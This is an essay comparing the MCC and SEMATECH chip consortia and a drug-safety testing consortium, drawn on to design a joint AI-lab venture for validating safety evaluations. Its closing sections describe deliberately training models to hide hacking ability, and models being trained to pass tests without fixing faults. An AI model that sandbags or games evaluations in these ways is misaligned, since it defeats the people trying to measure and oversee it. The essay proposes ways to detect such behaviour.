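William Norris, the founder of the computer maker Control Data, led the effort to create MCC in 1982. Japanese electronics companies were beating their American competitors, and Japan planned a "fifth-generation" computer that would approximate human thought. Norris wanted American companies to pool money for "pre-competitive research", whose results each member could use in its own products. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* recounts that the companies were so reluctant to share information that Norris needed the Japanese threat to recruit them. Ten joined at the start, including Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices. They chose Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, as chief executive.

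By January 1983 the Justice Department had given MCC "tentative clearance", TV Digest (1983) reported. MCC's backers were not satisfied, because the department could still change its mind and competitors could still sue. A Control Data executive complained that the department "seems to enjoy the uncertainty", according to Multinational Monitor (1984), and supporters asked Congress to protect joint research from antitrust suits and damages.

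MCC had already had a chief executive for more than a year when Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in October 1984, although Texas Monthly writes that Congress "had to rewrite antitrust laws" for MCC to exist. The law made it safer for companies to join MCC, but they had been willing to start without it. MCC notified the government on December 21, 1984, and the Federal Register published the notice 27 days later.

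### How members paid for research and used it

Each founder paid $500,000 for shares in MCC and then paid extra for the research programmes it wanted. A company interested only in connecting chips did not have to pay for work on artificial intelligence. Other companies could become associates for $25,000 a year, which gave them limited information about MCC's work. Until 1988, associates could not take part in the research.

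MCC's members invested in return for a three-year lead in using the results, according to *Cooperation is key*, an interview with Inman. Each member then had to turn the research into products by itself, so MCC could study a common technical problem without knowing what any member planned to sell.

This separation meant that MCC's researchers often had to guess what would be useful. Jerry Werner, a former MCC researcher, told Texas Monthly that members hesitated to describe their problems in detail because their competitors might hear about them.

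### Why MCC declined

MCC's founders had expected members to lend it their researchers, who would later take the results back to their companies. But the companies would not part with their best people, and Inman did not want the ones they could spare, so he hired about 90 percent of the researchers from outside. Many were talented, but they had few contacts at the member companies, where MCC's reports often went unread. One employee in Dallas read a report that interested him but could not get the money for a two-day trip to MCC's offices in Austin.

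Some of MCC's research was also misdirected. MCC had planned projects lasting six to ten years in an industry that was changing much faster. It wrote most of its chip-design software in LISP, a programming language that none of its members adopted. An executive at Honeywell, a founding member, said his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and "didn't get anything for it". MCC's hardware group did better and improved how companies package and connect chips.

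Many of MCC's members had invested heavily in mainframe computers, and when that business collapsed, they found it easier to cut MCC's funding than to lay off their own staff. MCC's annual revenue fell from a peak of $70 million to about $40 million in 1994. It moved towards shorter projects and sought government contracts, which it had not needed at first.

MCC also let researchers form companies to sell inventions that members had ignored. One of these companies sold $3.5 million of software in its first full year. But members felt neglected as more staff turned to business ventures. Then the chip maker Staktek accused one of MCC's commercial partners of using its trade secrets, and a jury ordered MCC to pay more than $26 million. The two sides later settled, and a new chief executive closed the commercial arm.

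MCC's backers had worried about antitrust suits, but the lawsuit that nearly bankrupted MCC came from its move into products. AI labs that let a joint safety team sell test software or certificates would take on a similar risk.

### SEMATECH's members and money

Chip makers founded SEMATECH in 1987 because Japanese companies were making better chips more cheaply. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore later recalled that 80 to 90 percent of wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, got through production successfully in American factories, compared with 98 percent in Japanese factories (National Research Council, *Securing the Future*, 2003).

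SEMATECH's 14 early members included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. According to a history cited in *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003), they accounted for at least 75 percent of the American industry's sales. Members had to contribute 1 percent of their chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

The Defense Department matched SEMATECH members' contributions, up to $100 million a year, partly because it feared that the American military would depend on foreign chips. Congress first approved five years of funding and later extended it. The government had spent about $850 million by the time the subsidy ended in 1996.

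Unlike MCC, SEMATECH persuaded its members to lend it good people. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, usually for six months to two and a half years. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH, said companies needed to reward these employees when they returned, or the best ones would leave for competitors (National Academies).

### From production lines to equipment suppliers

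SEMATECH first planned to run two production lines, using memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T, and to teach members what it learned. The plan worked badly. Some members wanted the next generation of technology, while others wanted help with manufacturing. SEMATECH also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

The National Academy of Sciences' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) gives further reasons for abandoning this approach. Members' factories varied so much in quality that many could not have used an advanced process developed in Austin. The largest members also cared most about having reliable American suppliers of chipmaking machines, because they feared foreign companies could delay deliveries.

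SEMATECH therefore began paying suppliers to develop better machines, which it tested in its own plant. In 1991, about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier (Irwin and Klenow, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, 1996).

This work was easier to keep apart from members' products. Intel and Texas Instruments could buy the same improved machine and use it to make different chips. SEMATECH did not design chips, and its by-laws barred it from selling them. Members were also free to do any research on their own. According to Moore, companies had previously avoided talking to each other for antitrust reasons, except at certain conferences. At SEMATECH they found they were working on many of the same problems.

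These rules could not stop members from colluding elsewhere. Two companies from the memory-chip cartel, Infineon and Hynix (then part of Hyundai), joined SEMATECH as foreign members in the late 1990s, but their membership does not link the cartel to SEMATECH.

### Complaints from other chip makers

Smaller companies objected to SEMATECH's fees. A chip maker with $20 million in sales would have paid the $1 million minimum, which was 5 percent of its revenue, while one with $3 billion would have paid only 0.5 percent. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. Even if they had joined, they might have had little say over the research.

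Outsiders also complained that they could not buy new machines developed with SEMATECH's help. At first, equipment makers could not sell these machines to nonmembers for a year. The equipment makers disliked the rule too, because they lost customers. SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991, but members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else. SEMATECH had also kept its technical knowledge exclusive to members for two years before licensing it cheaply to other American firms, but it later dropped that rule too.

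SEMATECH could have defended the one-year delay as a way to stop nonmembers from benefiting without paying. But its members dominated the American industry and controlled access to equipment that their competitors wanted, so an excluded company would have had a serious argument under the *Associated Press* decision. Taxpayers also paid about half of SEMATECH's costs, which made it harder to justify making other American companies wait.

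SEMATECH admitted only American-owned companies at first. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese chip maker with operations in the United States (Hitachi according to Irwin and Klenow, NEC according to Flamm and Wang). Two members, LSI Logic and Micron, announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and a third, Harris, followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH was giving money to equipment makers instead of developing better ways to make chips. While supporters were asking Congress to renew the subsidy, Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) argued that SEMATECH's record should be "a warning rather than a blueprint".

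### Did members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow compared the share of revenue that SEMATECH members and nonmembers spent on research. Their data covered 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 members.

| | Research spending as a share of sales, before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Nonmembers | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members spent more after SEMATECH began, but nonmembers' spending rose much faster. Newer companies tend to spend more on research, which could explain the difference. Irwin and Klenow therefore allowed for each company's age, its usual spending and industry-wide changes. They estimated that membership had reduced members' research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of their sales. In 1991 this came to about $300 million, even after counting their payments to SEMATECH.

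Irwin and Klenow thought members had saved money by avoiding duplication. If 14 companies would each spend $10 million testing the same machine, having SEMATECH test it once for $10 million and share the results saves them $130 million. Five members answered Irwin and Klenow's survey. Two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making their research more efficient, and the other three reported no change.

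Members may instead have made less effort and relied on each other's results. Spending figures cannot distinguish this from less duplicated research. Productivity data might have, since less research should eventually slow improvements in manufacturing, but Irwin and Klenow's productivity estimates were too imprecise. They also found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to nonmembers'. That is several times the estimated saving on research, so something else must have contributed.

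Flamm and Wang found serious faults in the study. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. The published table swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01. The matching estimate that gave large companies more weight was still a fall of 1.53 points, so the result depended heavily on the method. The sample also left out IBM, AT&T and Motorola because it covered only companies whose main business was chips.

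Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were still imprecise. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' spending somewhat, but that this did not show whether the research was worth doing. They also pointed out that joint research can encourage new projects. If two companies share the cost of the early stages, each may find it worthwhile to pay for a later stage that it would otherwise have skipped.

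### Did members benefit?

Flamm and Wang describe a different approach by Link, Teece and Finan, who asked members what they had gained from a sample of projects completed by April 1993 and calculated the return on the members' investment. The members had never consistently tracked these gains, so many of the answers were guesses. When a company would not guess, the researchers counted its benefit as zero, which probably made the return look lower than it was. Choosing only completed projects may have made it look higher, if unsuccessful projects were less likely to be finished. The researchers did not try to measure benefits to customers or other companies.

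Another study, by Horrigan, looked at share prices after SEMATECH announced technical progress. The shares of members that made both chips and computers, such as IBM, rose strongly, while those of companies that mainly made chips, such as Intel, barely moved. Some nonmembers also seemed to gain. These results fit the idea that cheaper or better chips helped the companies that used them.

Flamm and Wang are more convinced by the fact that members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996. This shows that many of them valued SEMATECH, but it does not prove that the public benefited, because companies would also pay to belong to a profitable cartel.

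American chip makers regained much of their market share after SEMATECH began, but this is weak evidence that the consortium worked. The dollar had fallen, the United States had signed a trade agreement with Japan, and demand had shifted from memory chips toward microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might explain most of the recovery.

### How AI labs compare

| | MCC | SEMATECH | Frontier AI labs |
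|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 10 founders, later 21 shareholders | 14 early members, 11 by 1993 | About five labs, three of them in close talks |
| Foreign rival | Japanese computer makers | Japanese chip makers | Chinese developers, some months behind |
| Public funding | None at first, almost 40% of the budget by 1994 | About half the budget until 1996 | Government institutes test models, but no joint venture has a subsidy like SEMATECH's |
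| What members shared | Long-range research | Manufacturing methods, equipment tests | Test access, safety findings, reportedly warnings about copying |
| Separation from products | Easy, but members then ignored much of the research | Fairly easy, because members made different chips with the same machines | Easy for tests of public models, hard for training methods and unreleased models |
| Harm to prevent | Lost sales to Japan | Lost sales, military dependence on foreign chips | Misuse, accidents and loss of control |

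The last row matters most. Chip makers that did poor research would themselves lose sales, so they had a strong reason to make SEMATECH work. Customers give AI labs much less reason to fund research on preventing bioweapons. Fear of Japanese competitors also gave chip makers a reason to do the research SEMATECH was set up to do, while fear of Chinese competitors gives AI labs more reason to stop distillation or work together on capabilities than to spend time on safety.

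### What the labs could copy

The labs could copy SEMATECH's ban on selling products and its policy of leaving members free to do their own research. A joint safety venture's by-laws should bar it from building commercial models and from deciding when members release theirs.

SEMATECH's work with suppliers would also suit AI labs, which could jointly pay outside companies to develop better testing software. This would require less contact between rival research teams than developing it together. But the suppliers should be free to sell the software to everyone immediately. A one-year delay like SEMATECH's would leave other developers' customers less safe and give those developers a reason to sue. MCC's three-year lead would be worse, since it would outlast several generations of AI models.

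Researchers on loan from member labs are useful for some joint projects but risky for others. If they spend a year building a shared test for deception, they can take it back to their own labs and make sure people use it, as SEMATECH's engineers did with manufacturing methods. But researchers who test a competitor's unreleased models would return knowing too much about that competitor's work. For that testing, the labs would do better to hire permanent outside staff, as MCC did, and require the model's owner to assign an engineer to read the staff's reports and fix the faults they find.

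MCC's system of letting members pay only for the programmes they want would help labs with different interests, but they might all decline to fund research that mainly protects outsiders. SEMATECH's fixed dues would prevent this, but its $1 million minimum would be too high for a small developer. Charging every member the same percentage of its AI revenue would be fairer. The venture could publish the research it funded on dangerous capabilities, except for details that would help an attacker.

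AI labs should not coordinate the timing of new technology as chip makers did. Moore said the industry had to move to larger wafers "in lock step" because suppliers could not afford to develop equipment for two new sizes in turn. Even then, some suppliers complained that SEMATECH had started too early, leaving them with machines that chip makers were not ready to buy. The labs have no similar need to introduce new models or safeguards together, and an agreement on when to do so could be an output restraint.

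SEMATECH was judged by whether its members kept paying after the subsidy ended. A government that funded joint safety research could not use that test, because labs might stop paying for excellent research on bioweapons when the benefits go to everyone else. The government would have to judge the research by the faults it found and whether developers fixed them, and might have to keep paying for as long as the danger lasts.

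## Drug companies' joint research on safety testing

Since 2006, drug companies in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium have tried out each other's methods for checking whether a drug damages the kidneys, liver or other organs. These tests detect harm before a product reaches the public, so they are closer to what AI labs would share than the research chip makers pooled to make better and cheaper products.

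### What drug makers mean by precompetitive research

Drug companies call research precompetitive when all of them can use the results and none competes by selling them. A urine test that reveals kidney damage is one example. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015) explains that when regulators approve a drug, its maker collects the profits, but when they accept a new safety test, every drug developer can use it and patients benefit too.

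A candidate drug is not a suitable subject for this kind of joint research. Suppose two companies are developing pills for the same heart condition, and one tells the other that its pill harms rats' kidneys. The second company now knows that its competitor will probably be late or drop out, so it can slow its own work or plan a higher price. The companies could instead have compared the urine tests they use to detect kidney damage, without revealing anything about either pill.

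A drug company also gains less from keeping a safety test secret than from keeping a drug secret. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put limited weight on companies' in-house tests because no independent party had checked them, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006). A secret test could help a company abandon an unsafe drug early, but it did little to convince the FDA that a drug was safe.

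The word "precompetitive" has no special force in antitrust law. A court would look at what the companies actually exchanged and agreed.

### How the consortium works

The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), an Arizona nonprofit founded in 2005, runs the consortium. Eight drug companies joined at the start, including Merck, Novartis and Pfizer. The companies pay a membership fee and contribute studies. The FDA advises the consortium and helps pay for its work through a grant, but is not a member.

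The founding members agreed on a procedure:

1. A company discloses the details of a test it has developed.
2. Another member runs the test to see whether it gets the same results.
3. C-Path collects and summarises the results for the FDA.
4. The FDA decides whether the test is reliable, and can then recommend it to the whole industry.

Checking a toxicity test requires toxic substances, but a company would rather not tell competitors which of its own drugs are toxic. The members mostly avoided this problem by using substances already known to harm kidneys, such as the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin. The FDA's review of the results identifies one Merck substance only as "carbapenem A". In later work on pancreas damage, members also used "proprietary drug candidates". C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* does not name them, so readers can see how well the test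 worked without learning whose drugs were toxic.

### The kidney tests of 2008

Doctors usually check for kidney damage with two blood tests, creatinine and urea nitrogen, which can miss early injury. The consortium considered 22 other biomarkers, or measurable signs of what is happening in the body. It submitted only seven, all measured in urine, because it had too little data on many of the others. The table combines figures from the European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) and the FDA's *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009).

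| | Novartis | Merck | FDA laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat studies | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| Substances that harm kidneys | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Comparison substances that do not | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| New markers measured | KIM-1, clusterin, total protein, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor-3 | KIM-1 |

In its main experiments, Novartis used 96 rats per substance, according to the National Academies' *Qualifying Biomarkers*. It tested four dose levels, including zero, and killed rats on four dates to examine their kidneys, with six rats for each combination of dose and date. The consortium's members also had to agree on what counted as damage, so they drew up a common list of 12 main kinds of kidney lesion.

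The researchers then compared each marker with pathologists' microscope findings. They scored each marker by its "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged animal has a higher reading than a randomly chosen undamaged one. Scores run from 0.5 for a useless marker to 1 for a perfect one. For damage to the kidney's tubules, KIM-1 scored 0.89 and clusterin 0.85 on Novartis's data, compared with 0.75 for urea nitrogen and 0.72 for creatinine. For damage to the kidney's filters, cystatin C scored 0.90 and creatinine only 0.55.

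In earlier analyses, KIM-1 scored 0.99 on cisplatin alone and 0.95 on all ten Novartis substances. The second score was lower partly because one of the substances damaged a part of the kidney that does not produce KIM-1. The score of 0.89 comes from the final analysis, which also counted dosed animals without visible damage.

The consortium applied to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency together in June 2007. By November it had made eight more submissions to answer both agencies' questions. In April 2008 the FDA (2008) accepted all seven markers for voluntary use in rat studies, alongside the existing blood tests and microscopic examination of tissue, but not for routine monitoring of people. The European agency reached much the same conclusion, and Japan's regulator accepted the markers in 2010.

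The members had checked each other's work less thoroughly than one would expect from their founding agreement. KIM-1 was the only new marker that all three laboratories measured, and cisplatin and gentamicin were the only harmful substances they all used. Blank and colleagues also complained that most pathologists knew which animals had received which treatment, which could have made the markers look more accurate than they were. The pathologists had examined only one thin slice of one kidney per animal.

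These criticisms are a good argument for involving a regulator. The companies claimed that several of the markers could already help in early human trials, but the agencies allowed that use only case by case and published their reasons. The FDA was not entirely independent, since its own laboratory had supplied some of the KIM-1 data, but the European agency had contributed no data to the submission.

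Progress since then has been slow. In 2018 the FDA accepted a combined measure of six urine markers for early trials in healthy volunteers, based on data from the consortium and the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. In November 2025, according to C-Path, it accepted GLDH, a marker of liver injury. The consortium is still active, and its members have shared more than 90 laboratory and animal studies and more than ten human studies. But C-Path now lists five corporate members, down from 18 in 2015, and two of the five, Roche and Genentech, belong to the same group.

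### Pooling old data and publishing new data

Drug companies also have archives of old animal studies. In 2010 a European project called eTOX began combining several thousand of them so that researchers could build software to predict whether a new chemical would be toxic. Each company decided how sensitive its own records were, according to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*.

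A British nonprofit, Lhasa Limited, held the database as an "honest broker", so the companies did not have to trust each other with their most sensitive records. Lhasa had done similar work before and already had suitable software. Only Lhasa and the company that owned a confidential record could see it, as *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* explains. To use one, a researcher had to sign a secrecy agreement with its owner. Other records were open to all participants or to the public.

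This arrangement limits what competitors learn about each other, and most of the studies are old. Its weakness is that a company can withhold its most embarrassing results. eTRANSAFE has since succeeded eTOX. Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *eTRANSAFE*, credit eTOX with getting 30 public and private participants to share data. It is unclear whether the eTOX database is still in use.

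The International Serious Adverse Event Consortium looked for genetic differences that explain why a drug badly harms a few patients and not others. Its funders included nine drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, according to *Shared Genetic Risk Factors Across Carbamazepine‐Induced Hypersensitivity Reactions*. The nonprofit supported published research and let outside scientists apply to its data committee for access to genetic data. *Genome Wide Analysis of Drug-Induced Torsades de Pointes* used the consortium's data to compare the genes of patients whose medicines had caused a dangerous heart rhythm. It found no common genetic variant with a large effect. Publishing that result saved competitors and universities from repeating the search. It is unclear whether the consortium still funds new research.

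### How these groups manage antitrust risk

Most of the antitrust protection comes from the subject of the research. The companies exchange information about tests, old studies or patients' genes, and each keeps control of its own drugs and prices. A nonprofit holds the data, and outsiders can eventually read many of the results.

Some groups also publish an antitrust policy. PACT studies ways to run clinical trials partly outside hospitals and clinics. In its one-paragraph *Anti-Trust Statement* (2024), it promises to obey US antitrust law and publish what it learns. Members who have doubts about a discussion agree to raise them and "collectively seek remediation". This safeguard is weak because members who have started to collude are unlikely to report each other. A rule that lets a lawyer stop the meeting would be better. C-Path's website describes the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium's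 work in detail but does not set out the members' antitrust rules.

No antitrust challenge to any of these groups is publicly known. This is encouraging for AI labs but does not prove that the groups' contracts are lawful, because few people had a reason to sue. Patients lose nothing when drug companies find better kidney tests. A company with a competing test could still sell it, since the FDA made the new markers voluntary. The eTOX project was European, so its record is weak evidence about American law.

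Drug companies could still misuse such a group. If a new marker would show that several members' drugs were harmful, the members might agree to abandon the marker before regulators heard of it. The government accused American carmakers of a similar plan to hold back smog controls. Having the FDA advise the consortium from the start makes such a secret agreement harder to carry out.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

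A drug company must provide safety data to get permission to sell a drug. Once regulators have accepted a test, the company can use it without arguing each time about whether it works. Sauer and colleagues call this "regulatory certainty", and it is a large part of what members pay for. So companies wanted the kidney markers even though the FDA did not make them compulsory.

AI labs have much less to gain than drug companies from validating safety tests together, because no American agency has to approve a model before a lab sells it. Government institutes test some models, but a good result does not entitle a lab to anything. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could change this if auditors give more weight to validated tests. For now, labs would validate tests mainly for themselves and their customers.

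Patents are a second difference. A drug's patent discloses what the drug is made of but still stops competitors from copying it. AI labs rely more on secrecy, so a leak about an unreleased model can hurt them more. Even with patents, Sauer and colleagues say, drug companies withheld data on new markers to protect their competitive position and because their lawyers worried about liability for unsafe drugs. AI labs have the same worries, so a joint venture that depends on voluntary donations of data may get very little.

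A toxicity test also does little to make a drug more attractive to patients, whereas some AI evaluations measure abilities that customers pay for. A joint venture between AI labs should therefore begin with tests for faults that no customer wants, such as a model deliberately hiding its abilities.

A further problem with AI evaluations is that a lab can train a model to pass a test without fixing the underlying fault, whereas a drug company cannot make a damaged kidney stop releasing KIM-1. Pathologists could also check under a microscope whether a kidney was really damaged, and AI researchers have no equivalent check. If a test finds no deception in a model, the model may be honest or the test may be bad.

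AI labs may also have less time than the drug companies had. The consortium needed two years to get its first markers accepted and another ten to get a set accepted for human trials. Its research stayed relevant because rat kidneys did not change in that time, but a frontier model may be obsolete within months.

### A venture to validate AI evaluations

AI labs have no equivalent of a microscope for checking directly whether a model has a fault, but they could copy the way drug companies used cisplatin. The companies already knew that cisplatin harms kidneys, so a test that missed the damage was a bad test. AI researchers can similarly train a fault into a small model on purpose and check whether a test detects it.

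Suppose five labs want to know which tests can catch a model that hides its hacking ability. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Sign one contract.** NIST, the federal standards institute, built its AI safety consortium on a single research agreement that every member signs. The labs could do the same through MLCommons, which would have to add any new members to its notification under the NCRPA.
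2. **Collect tests.** Each lab submits its best test and states exactly what the test should detect. Universities and startups can submit tests as well.
3. **Build the reference models.** Permanent staff, who work for none of the labs, take a model that anyone can download and make 40 versions of it. They train 20 to hide their hacking ability and leave the other 20 honest. Only the staff know which are which.
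4. **Swap the tests.** Two labs that did not design a test run it on all 40 models. This avoids the main faults of the kidney studies, in which the laboratories shared few substances and the pathologists often knew which animals had received them.
5. **Score the results.** There are 400 ways to pair a dishonest model with an honest one. If a test gives the dishonest model the higher suspicion score in 340 of those pairs, it scores 0.85.
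6. **Ask for an outside verdict.** The staff send everything, including the failures, to the US and UK government institutes that test AI models. The institutes publish an opinion on what each test is good for, much as the FDA accepted the kidney markers only for rats.

Up to this point, no lab has shared information about its own products with another, so the antitrust risk is small as long as the contract also leaves each lab free to use other tests and to release its models when it chooses.

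Next, each lab would run the best tests on its own unreleased models and report the results to the staff under a codename. The staff could publish the results after the models were released. A lab worried about liability might refuse, but the venture would still have learned which tests work.

The venture should publish how each test works but keep some of the reference models secret, so it can check whether a test still catches the fault after developers have had time to train against it. Approval of a test should expire after a year unless the test also works on newer models.

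The biggest scientific doubt is whether a fault that researchers plant in a small model resembles one that develops on its own in a large model. Blank and colleagues criticized the kidney studies for a related reason. The doses were so high that the damage was already extensive when researchers examined it, so the studies could not show which part of the kidney a marker was detecting. The staff should therefore include models with only a faint version of the fault. When a lab finds a real case in one of its own models, it could run the tests in-house and tell the staff which tests detected the fault.
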